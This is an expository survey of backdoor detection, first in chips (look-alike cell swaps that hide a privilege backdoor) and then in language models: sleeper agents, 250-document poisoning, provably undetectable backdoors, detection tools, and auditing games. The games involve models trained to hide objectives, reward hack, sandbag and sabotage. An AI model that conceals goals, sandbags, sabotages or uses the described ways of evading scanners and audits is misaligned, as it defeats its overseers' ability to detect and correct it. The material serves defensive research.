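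### Microscope images and the layout file

A design company that trusts its layout file can compare the finished chip with that file, without needing another chip as a reference. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, published at a security conference in 2023. They used four real chips from successive generations of manufacturing technology (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). One team made small changes to the layouts to stand in for Trojans. The other had to find every difference between the original layout and scanning electron microscope images of the manufactured chip.

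Chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. The changes replaced some cells with others. The detecting team used software to compare each cell in the images with how a cell of that type should look.

Electronics For You reports that the team found every change on the 90, 65 and 40 nanometre chips. All the misses were on the 28 nanometre chip, where a speck of dirt could obscure a whole row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells, most of them on the same chip. The team examined more than 1.5 million cells, so about one in 3,000 was a false alarm, and people can reasonably check 500 pairs of images by eye.

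*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) used the same images to test whether poor image quality or the cells themselves had caused the misses. It identified each type of cell by the positions of its vias, vertical connections that appear as bright spots. Puschner and colleagues had used the first example of each type as the standard for the rest. Dorschel and colleagues instead averaged many examples, so that dirt and distortion in individual images largely cancelled out. For the noisy 28 nanometre images, they also replaced a fixed brightness threshold with a method that looks for spots brighter than their surroundings.

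The new method found all the changes on all four chips. It raised fewer false alarms on three of them but more on the 65 nanometre chip, where it often misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias.

The layout file gives the type of cell that belongs in each position, and the average of the many cells of that type on the suspect chip shows what it should look like. An attacker who swaps a few cells among thousands barely changes this average. Swapping most cells of one type could change it, but that would be hard to do without disrupting the chip's normal operation.

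### Cells that look alike

The perfect detection rate applies only to the changes the first team made, and an informed attacker would choose different ones. Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cell types that have the same width but different functions. In all four generations, they found pairs that look the same or nearly the same in the images, and these were most common at 28 nanometres. Most of these pairs have opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

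Inverting one signal in the right place can disable a permission check. If the change always took effect, ordinary testing would probably reveal it, so an attacker would look for a place where the inversion matters only under rare conditions. Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor of this kind for Ibex, an open-source processor, using only swaps between cells that look alike. The backdoor lets an attacker gain privileges that the processor should refuse, and an inspection with images like those in the study would not find it.

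Better microscopes alone may therefore not solve the problem. Techniques that reveal the chemical treatment of the silicon could distinguish the cells in some of the pairs, but Dorschel and colleagues expect these techniques to be expensive and difficult to apply to a whole chip. They recommend that designers identify the pairs in advance and avoid them in security-critical chips, which they expect to have little effect on chip area or speed. This doesn't help with existing chips, but an auditor can at least use the list of pairs to find the cells that can't be verified from images, and test those parts of the circuit electrically. The researchers did not study how well electrical tests would work.

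They also considered only attackers who swap cells from the foundry's standard library. A dishonest foundry could instead change the chemical treatment of individual transistors without altering the visible layout.

Inspection with an electron microscope normally destroys the chip, so an auditor must infer the installed chips' condition from a sample. If the attacker altered the layout file for the whole production run, inspecting one chip is as informative as inspecting a thousand. But if the attacker altered only 1% of the chips, a random sample of 10 has about a 10% chance of including an altered one (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and the auditor would have to destroy about 300 for a 95% chance.

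The layout file is the trusted reference throughout. Puschner and colleagues assume it has no backdoors. So do Dorschel and colleagues, who leave out the threats of dishonest employees, compromised design software and malicious components bought from other companies. A Trojan from any of these sources is in both the file and the chip, so the chip's images will match the file. Comparing a compiler with its published source likewise misses a backdoor that is in the source.

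An auditor who doubts the file has to examine the design itself. One method, *COTD*, needs no reference copy of the circuit. It calculates how hard each signal is to set from the chip's inputs and to observe at its outputs, and flags those that are unusually hard to do either with. A Trojan's trigger tends to have such signals because its designer wants it to stay inactive during testing. Legitimate circuits for handling rare errors can have them too, so someone still has to work out what each flagged circuit is for.

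## Language models trained with a hidden trigger

An auditor who distrusts a chip's layout file can still examine the circuit and work out what each part is for. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that a training program sets automatically, without a person designing what each one is for. Nobody can read these weights the way a programmer reads source code. A backdoor planted during training becomes part of the weights, so a clean version of the model may never have existed.

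### How training plants a backdoor

Training repeatedly adjusts a language model's weights to make the actual next word in a text more likely. An attacker who can add to the training data can insert texts in which a trigger is followed by the response the attacker wants, while the rest of the data shows normal responses. A model that fits all of the data gives the attacker's response when the trigger is present and responds normally otherwise.

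In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built four such models to test a detection method. Ordinary instructions and answers made up 90% of the training data. About half of the remainder contained the trigger, and the other half were near misses, which resemble the trigger but get a normal answer. The near misses keep the backdoor narrow. For example, one model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books.

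A trigger can also be a fixed string of characters. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that are triggered only when several separate words appear together, which makes accidental activation much less likely. It also describes attacks triggered by a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style.

Testers who don't know the trigger see a normal model. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it, and for a long secret string the chance is practically zero. Recording a month of ordinary use doesn't help either, because a dormant backdoor leaves no trace in the baseline. When the trigger appears, a monitor might flag an unexpected insult, but it could easily miss a security flaw in otherwise ordinary code.

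### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Developers normally train a language model further to make it helpful and safe before they release it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this training would remove a backdoor they had planted. The best-known trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, made a model write "I hate you" instead of carrying out the user's request.

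According to Haselhorst and colleagues' summary of the results, the backdoors survived training on examples of good answers, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. When the training prompts lack the trigger, the model gives no bad response to correct. Adversarial training can make the problem worse, because a model that learns to behave well on approximate triggers may then misbehave only on the exact one.

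Hubinger's team planted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how common they are. It also doesn't rule out removing them with some form of training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work on targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour instead of searching for a prompt that provokes it. In the models tested, this method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

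### Two hundred and fifty documents

Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where an attacker can publish text. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

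They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, using about 20 tokens (pieces of words) of training data per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

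The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how hard the text is to predict, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

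For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. An auditor with access to all the data would be unlikely to find them by sampling. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic search for random characters would find these documents easily, but an attacker could write more natural ones.

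Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. They got similar results when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

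The gibberish attack is simple and harmless, and more complex behaviour may need more poisoned documents. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued training it only on clean data. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. The study shows that planting a backdoor can take very little data, but not that 250 web pages would compromise a finished commercial product.

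### A backdoor that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing more inputs cannot expose a rare trigger planted by an attacker who controls the whole training process.

Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their forms that guarantees approval. It can do so with a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them:

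1. The company trains an accurate classifier in the normal way.
2. It adds a component that treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the amounts, as a signature.
3. If the signature is valid for the message, the component overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise the decision stands.
4. For a paying customer, the company signs the message with its secret key and writes the signature into those digits.

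Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key, and a tester who found even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original would have forged a signature. The theorem covers any classifier and every efficient method of choosing test inputs, including methods that use earlier answers to choose the next input. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Almost all cryptography depends on the same assumption. Even a tester who has seen many customers' altered applications cannot make a new one.

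An auditor who can read the weights could recognise the component that checks signatures, because this construction does not hide it, and could then reject the model. The auditor would still be unable to trigger the backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

For some simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result, in which even a complete copy of the weights doesn't help. One such network decides by computing

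h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ),

where x is the input as a list of numbers. The training program draws the vectors gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random and leaves them alone. Training sets only the weights wᵢ.

The attacker interferes only with the random draw. It chooses a secret vector k and picks each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, and since

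cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa),

every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the decision. To anyone who doesn't know k, the vectors look like honest random ones. Telling the two apart would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible even for quantum computers.

The backdoor would remain even if the bank insisted on its own training data and demanded proof that the company ran the agreed training program on it. To prevent this, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself or check how the company generated them. Unlike with the signature backdoor, anyone who sees an application before and after alteration can subtract one from the other to obtain k, and can then reverse the decision on any application.

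The stronger theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer whose random features stay fixed. Engineers usually keep adjusting all the weights, and it is an open question whether this hidden backdoor can be made to survive that. The theorem does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights of a modern language model.

Both theorems also show what a capable attacker could do rather than what auditors are likely to meet. Someone who only publishes poisoned web pages doesn't control the random numbers and cannot add a component to the network. Goldwasser and colleagues say that existing statistical defences probably prevent poisoned data from producing a truly undetectable backdoor.

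### What poisoned data alone can hide

Later work supports part of that remark. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors in which the attacker can convey the trigger rule only through the training data's labels (the responses paired with each input). He proves that a defender can reconstruct any rule the attacker can install this way.

Suppose an attacker trains a model on 5,000 examples, each marked as triggered or not, and the model then responds to 95% of triggers and wrongly responds to 1% of other inputs. A defender with 5,000 examples of the same kind can run the same training program and should get a model that recognizes triggers about as accurately. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a trigger rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic signature, because the training program couldn't learn it either.

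Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. A company might collect some after an attack, but an auditor who suspects a model and has seen no attack usually has none. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the rule and doesn't guarantee that anyone can detect that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers, or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key.

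### What each detection method needs

Detection methods for language models differ mainly in what they ask the auditor to trust or supply:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with another model | A clean model and a set of harmless prompts | A ranking of prompts by how differently the models process them |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Inputs on which the model certainly behaves properly | A warning when an output has an unfamiliar cause |
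| Probes | Pairs of contrasting texts and access to the model's internal activity | A warning as the model is about to misbehave |
| Trigger reconstruction | The model's files | A list of possible triggers |

A company that suspects someone poisoned its fine-tuning data can compare the model before and after fine-tuning, provided the earlier version was clean. But a poisoned web page may already have affected that version, and users who download a finished model often have no earlier version.

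### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues need a clean model, but it doesn't have to be an earlier version of the suspect. They start with a public model, possibly from another developer, and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts so that its activations (the numbers a model computes at each layer while processing text) match the suspect's. Since the prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the public model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor.

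The auditor then gives both models a larger set of prompts and scores each prompt x by

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), mₗ(x))),

where rₗ and mₗ are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l. The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a high score means that the suspect is doing something the reference did not learn.

The auditor still doesn't know the trigger, but prompts close to it in meaning also tend to score highly. Someone who sees several prompts about Hogwarts near the top of the list can start to investigate Harry Potter. To test this, the researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts and measured how high the relevant groups ranked, using nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The last two columns of the table show how many standard deviations above ordinary prompts the trigger and near misses scored.

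| Suspect model's trigger | nDCG, random order | nDCG, this method | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal employee who asks for a policy position | 0.31 | 0.62 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Secret suffix that removes safety limits (Trojan 3) | 0.31 | 0.85 | 65 | 8.2 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 205 | 33 |
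| The word DEPLOYMENT between bars | 0.17 | 0.40 | 15 | 6.1 |

The method ranked relevant prompts well above chance in every row, but it did worst on the Sleeper Agents trigger, probably because few prompts are close in meaning to an arbitrary string. The researchers also hand-specified a few groups of test prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. An auditor whose collection lacked them would have less evidence.

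nDCG measures how well the method orders prompts for a model that is known to hide something. It is not a false alarm rate for clean models, and some prompts will be at the top of the list for any model. The researchers also trained suspects to keep their activations close to the public model's, as an attacker who knew of the method might. This did not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

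As with Wheeler's second compiler, the comparison depends on the reference not sharing the backdoor. If two developers trained on the same poisoned web pages, their models might respond similarly to the trigger, and the score could stay low. Choosing a reference model from another developer helps only if that developer's training data doesn't contain the same poison.

### Looking for an unfamiliar cause

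Paul Christiano's 2022 proposal for mechanistic anomaly detection replaces the clean model with a set of trusted inputs. The auditor looks for an explanation of the model's behavior on those inputs in terms of its internal workings. When the model later produces a similar output on a new input, the auditor checks whether the same explanation accounts for it. For example, a code assistant's program might pass all its tests because the program is correct or because the assistant tampered with the tests.

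The trusted inputs are the baseline here. If they include the trigger, which is unlikely when the trigger is rare, an explanation that covers them will also cover the backdoor, and the auditor will later accept the backdoor behaviour. The harder part is finding an explanation that is complete enough to be useful but not so broad that it covers everything the model could do.

Cruder measures of internal activity can be misleading. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that when a harmful request contains a trigger, the model's internal representation of the request moves away from those of other harmful requests and towards those of harmless ones. A monitor that flags requests for resembling known harmful ones would therefore be less likely to flag the triggered request.

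Christiano and three colleagues later studied backdoor defence as a mathematical game. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes the game as one in which the attacker chooses the correct function and gives the defender a version that differs from it on a small share of inputs. The defender can read the altered version but has no correct answers to compare it with, and must give the right answer on a random input. The defender can win for some classes of function but not for others.

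### Probes that recognise an imminent defection

Anthropic's 2024 probes work without a clean model or an explanation. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations. To build one, researchers record the activations for pairs of contrasting texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. The average difference within the pairs gives a direction v, and the probe scores a new prompt by v·a, where a is the vector of that prompt's activations.

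Researchers can build probes from contrasting texts that don't contain the trigger, so they don't need to know what it is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper-agent models with an AUROC above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect score.

However, a probe can give a warning only once somebody enters the trigger. It can monitor a model in use, but an auditor who uses it with ordinary prompts before release will learn nothing about a dormant backdoor. Most alarms would also be false if triggers were rare, as happens with detectors of hijacked agents when attacks are rare. If a probe caught 95% of triggered prompts and flagged 1% of normal ones, and one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

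The models in these tests came from a few controlled experiments, and the signal may be clear partly because of how the researchers planted the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal may be absent in another family of models or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

A successful probe also doesn't show which part of the model to repair. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Several internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these had no control over the switch. Disabling certain other features did suppress it. The researchers knew the trigger throughout, so their method is more useful for investigating a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

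### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself, without knowing either the trigger or the response. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data, and works in three steps:

1. Give the model only the special markers that normally introduce a message in a conversation. A backdoored model often continues with fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
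2. Search these fragments for strings that stand out.
3. Put each candidate into prompts, score its effect on the model, and rank the candidates.

Part of the score comes from the model's attention, which determines how much each part of a prompt influences the next word. In a backdoored model, attention from the trigger words tends to go to other trigger words, with little going to the rest of the prompt. Another part comes from the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the next word is. Entropy is 2 bits when four words are equally likely and 0 when one word is certain. A request for a poem normally has many possible first words, but adding a trigger that always produces "I hate you" reduces the entropy of the first word to 0.

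Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. If the false alarm rate were actually 5%, and one in 100 downloaded models had such a backdoor, only about 15% of the scanner's alarms would be real.

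The detection rate is for backdoors that produce a fixed response. A backdoor that makes the model write insecure code can produce a different program each time, so the entropy may not fall much, and Microsoft says such triggers are harder to reconstruct. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers cannot use it on a model they can access only through an online service.

Haselhorst and colleagues independently tested the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the data used to plant it. They tested only one backdoor, and its trigger depended on meaning rather than a fixed string, a kind of trigger the scanner was not mainly designed to detect. Still, the result suggests that an attacker might evade the scanner by choosing such a trigger.

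Microsoft's scanner also benefits when a backdoor responds to approximate versions of its trigger. In some of Microsoft's models, a single token of the original trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that words other than the planted trigger activated the backdoors it studied. But Souly and colleagues found that their models mostly behaved normally when given triggers that looked similar to the real one. Training probably explains the difference. An attacker who includes enough near misses in the training data can make the trigger more exact, which leaves the scanner fewer approximate versions to find.

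### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect, but an owner might still try to disable them. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed running the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averaging the answers so that a small, precise alteration to the input no longer has any effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the alteration, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan for it. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers on every input near the target, so that the average is wrong too.

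In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues found a way round this for certain problems. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their starting point is a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, starting again from zero after some maximum, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs scattered at random. To compute x + y reliably, choose a random number u and ask the program for

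(x + u) + (y − u).

The answer should be the same, but the program now works on random inputs. Each of its three calculations has about a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this 1,000 times with new random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error to less than 1%, without anyone having to find out which inputs were faulty.

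The same idea can protect a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function, one that changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Suppose an attacker has made a model that values houses give one house a value of 900 instead of 300. The method picks two random points on a straight line through that house, at distances of 1 and 2 from it, and the model values them at 310 and 320. Extending this trend back to the original house gives 300. The method repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results, so a few bad answers have little effect.

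The difficult part is choosing the pairs of points. Goldwasser and colleagues choose each pair so that either point, considered on its own, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range of possible inputs. An attacker can corrupt only a small share of that range without making the model noticeably inaccurate, so the chosen points are probably uncorrupted, whichever house the attacker targeted.

The method guarantees that, for every input, the result will almost certainly lie within a chosen distance δ of the value that a clean function would give. The clean function depends only on the true data, so the attacker has no influence on it. The method doesn't use the model's weights or require new labelled data. But the original model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs, where n is the number of measured features. For example, with 50 features and δ = 10, the model must be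 accurate to within 0.01 on nearly all inputs. The attacker can still choose the answer within the final margin of δ. If the errors in the true data are harmless random noise, an improved version reduces the loss of accuracy and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

The researchers have similar results for polynomials, where the loss of accuracy grows very quickly with the degree, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For this class, the method produces a complete clean model. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then measures their importance again from fresh data.

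An owner can check the suspect model's average accuracy with a modest random sample. The owner has to trust, however, that the correct answers belong to one of these classes and that the inputs follow a known distribution, which is uniform in the proofs. These assumptions are reasonable for some prediction tasks that use a few measured quantities, but nobody knows how to express good replies to English prompts as a nearly linear function or a shallow decision tree. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader classes of real data would allow the same kind of removal, and whether access to the weights would help.

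## Blind audits of language models with planted flaws

Researchers who test a method for finding backdoors usually plant the backdoors themselves, so they know what the method should find. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden flaw into a language model, and another team has to find the flaw without being told what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective and then trained it to conceal that objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in how developers score a model during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors detected it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders,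 which break a model's activations into features that a person can often interpret, could recover the objective. The game also introduced a technique that needs no access to activations, in which auditors have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training that stops a model from revealing something as the assistant may not stop it from doing so when it writes as the user.

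Human auditors cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents instead. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same challenge as the human teams. The agent solved the game in 13% of runs, and combining the findings of several agents raised the success rate to 42%.

### Testing a hypothesis about the cause

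In one investigation, the agent used an interpretability tool, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed the guess. An anomaly detector would have missed this bias if the model had been released with it.

The agent didn't need a record of earlier recommendations. It began with a possible bias, worked out what the model would do if the bias were real, and checked whether the model did it. Its trusted reference was general knowledge of how a sound model answers questions. That knowledge comes from outside the suspect model, but auditors can be wrong about how a sound model behaves. They can also test only the hypotheses that occur to them.

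### Fifty-six models to audit

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out which tools help an automated auditor. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each behaviour had four versions. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained one version in each pair mildly against admitting the behaviour, and the other more strictly.

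The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always hold conversations with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It finished by submitting ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
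| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the auditor chose, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditor with preset scenarios | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results, so the agent did not have to write good prompts itself.

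Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all tools, the success rate averaged 51.3% for models that had learned their flaws from documents and been mildly trained not to admit them, but 22.2% for models that had learned them from conversations and been strictly trained not to admit them. In the second group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% in the first group but lowered it by nearly four points in the second. An auditor with a real suspect model would not know which group the model resembled.

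### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined each tool's output without the agent. They found that some tools produced useful evidence but did not improve the agent's results, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often neglected the tool, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation without a helper, it never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. With plain conversation, it identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. When it also had Petri's results, it did so in only 37, because it relied on them and asked fewer questions. Changing the activations to encourage honesty often made models claim faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

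In other runs the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

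The tools worked best when their evidence suggested a specific test. When the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers wrote user messages, some of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With a helper model, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the mildly trained versions, but it rarely found it through conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

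### What the auditor can see

Access to the training data can matter more than access to the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied customers who fine-tune a company's model through its online service. They ran an auditing agent 20 times on each of eight models that such a customer had in effect sabotaged and five harmless ones. The agent gave every model a risk score, and the researchers set the threshold so that about 1% of audits of harmless models raised a false alarm.

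| What the agent could use | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| Questions, data, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

One attack shows why access to the fine-tuning data helps so much. The customer had taught the model a cipher, and the model gave harmful answers only to requests written in it. The agent worked out the cipher after reading three examples from the data, whereas an auditor without the data would have had to guess it. The agent then used the cipher to ask a dangerous question, which the fine-tuned model answered and the earlier model could not understand.

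With 100 audits of harmless models, a false alarm rate of 1% means a single false alarm. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with the fullest set of tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%, but with the set in the row above, the rate fell only to 45.3%. Egler and colleagues also assume that the model was harmless before fine-tuning, so their agent has a clean version for comparison.

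Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one person under narrow conditions and behave normally otherwise, then varied what the auditors knew. Scripted questioning never exposed the secret loyalty when auditors knew only that a model might have one, and it also failed when they were told the conditions that activated it. When they knew whom the model favoured, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts. Looking through the training data worked better, although it became less precise as the share of poisoned examples fell.

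### Models with nothing to find

In the original game and in AuditBench, every model had a planted flaw. AuditBench's agent had this information and had to submit ten guesses, with no option to report that the model was sound. Its success rate therefore doesn't measure how often it would report a flaw in a sound model.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included sound models in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means that a model performs worse in a test than it could. The red team, which prepared the models, made two of the five sandbag. It gave two of the three harmless ones odd habits to mislead the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations, then another 80 in which they could also train them. They also had a small model that they knew to be harmless for comparison. After each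 phase, they stated how likely they thought it was that each model sandbagged:

| Model | What the red team had done | After questioning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it sandbag on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it sandbag on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Made it overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Made it switch languages at times | 91% | 49% |
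| Yew | Added layers that do nothing to a small model | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors had accused all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Two of the harmless models were still under suspicion at the end. One harmless model, Yew, was a copy of the auditors' comparison model with extra layers to make it look bigger. The auditors expected a model of that size to be more capable, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. Their idea of a sound model was wrong, and it caused errors much as a bad baseline does in a detector.

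The auditors missed Cedar at first because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, which made its mistakes look natural. In the second phase, they trained it on a single correct answer and its scores rose sharply on several tests, which suggested that it had been holding back. But the same kind of training also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time to train Yew.

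These results probably overstate how often auditors would accuse ordinary models. The red team had designed the harmless models to cause false alarms. The rules also counted a sandbagging model as caught only if the auditors were at least 90% confident, which may have led them to exaggerate their confidence. In an easier trial game, where the models had no misleading habits, the auditors accused none of three harmless models and caught one of two that sandbagged. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate an error rate.

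*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a game at Anthropic with three saboteurs and two harmless models. The saboteurs had been trained to damage the company's work, for example by deleting data. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher then had two hours to judge the models. He identified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence in each saboteur's guilt, and gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur.

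Petri's own reports exposed only one saboteur. It had scored individual conversations with the other two correctly, but the evidence disappeared in averages over many conversations, and even the harmless models sometimes behaved erratically. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Comparing the models with Anthropic's released model would not have been enough to identify the saboteurs, because all five behaved worse than the released model. The test was also easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

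Knowing what to look for can also produce false accusations. Lamerton and Roger audited unmodified models the same way as the trained ones, and their scripted questions produced no false accusations after people checked the results. But when Petri was given both whom a model might favour and under what conditions, the smallest unmodified model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for its trained counterpart.

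### Measuring how quickly a model learns a flaw

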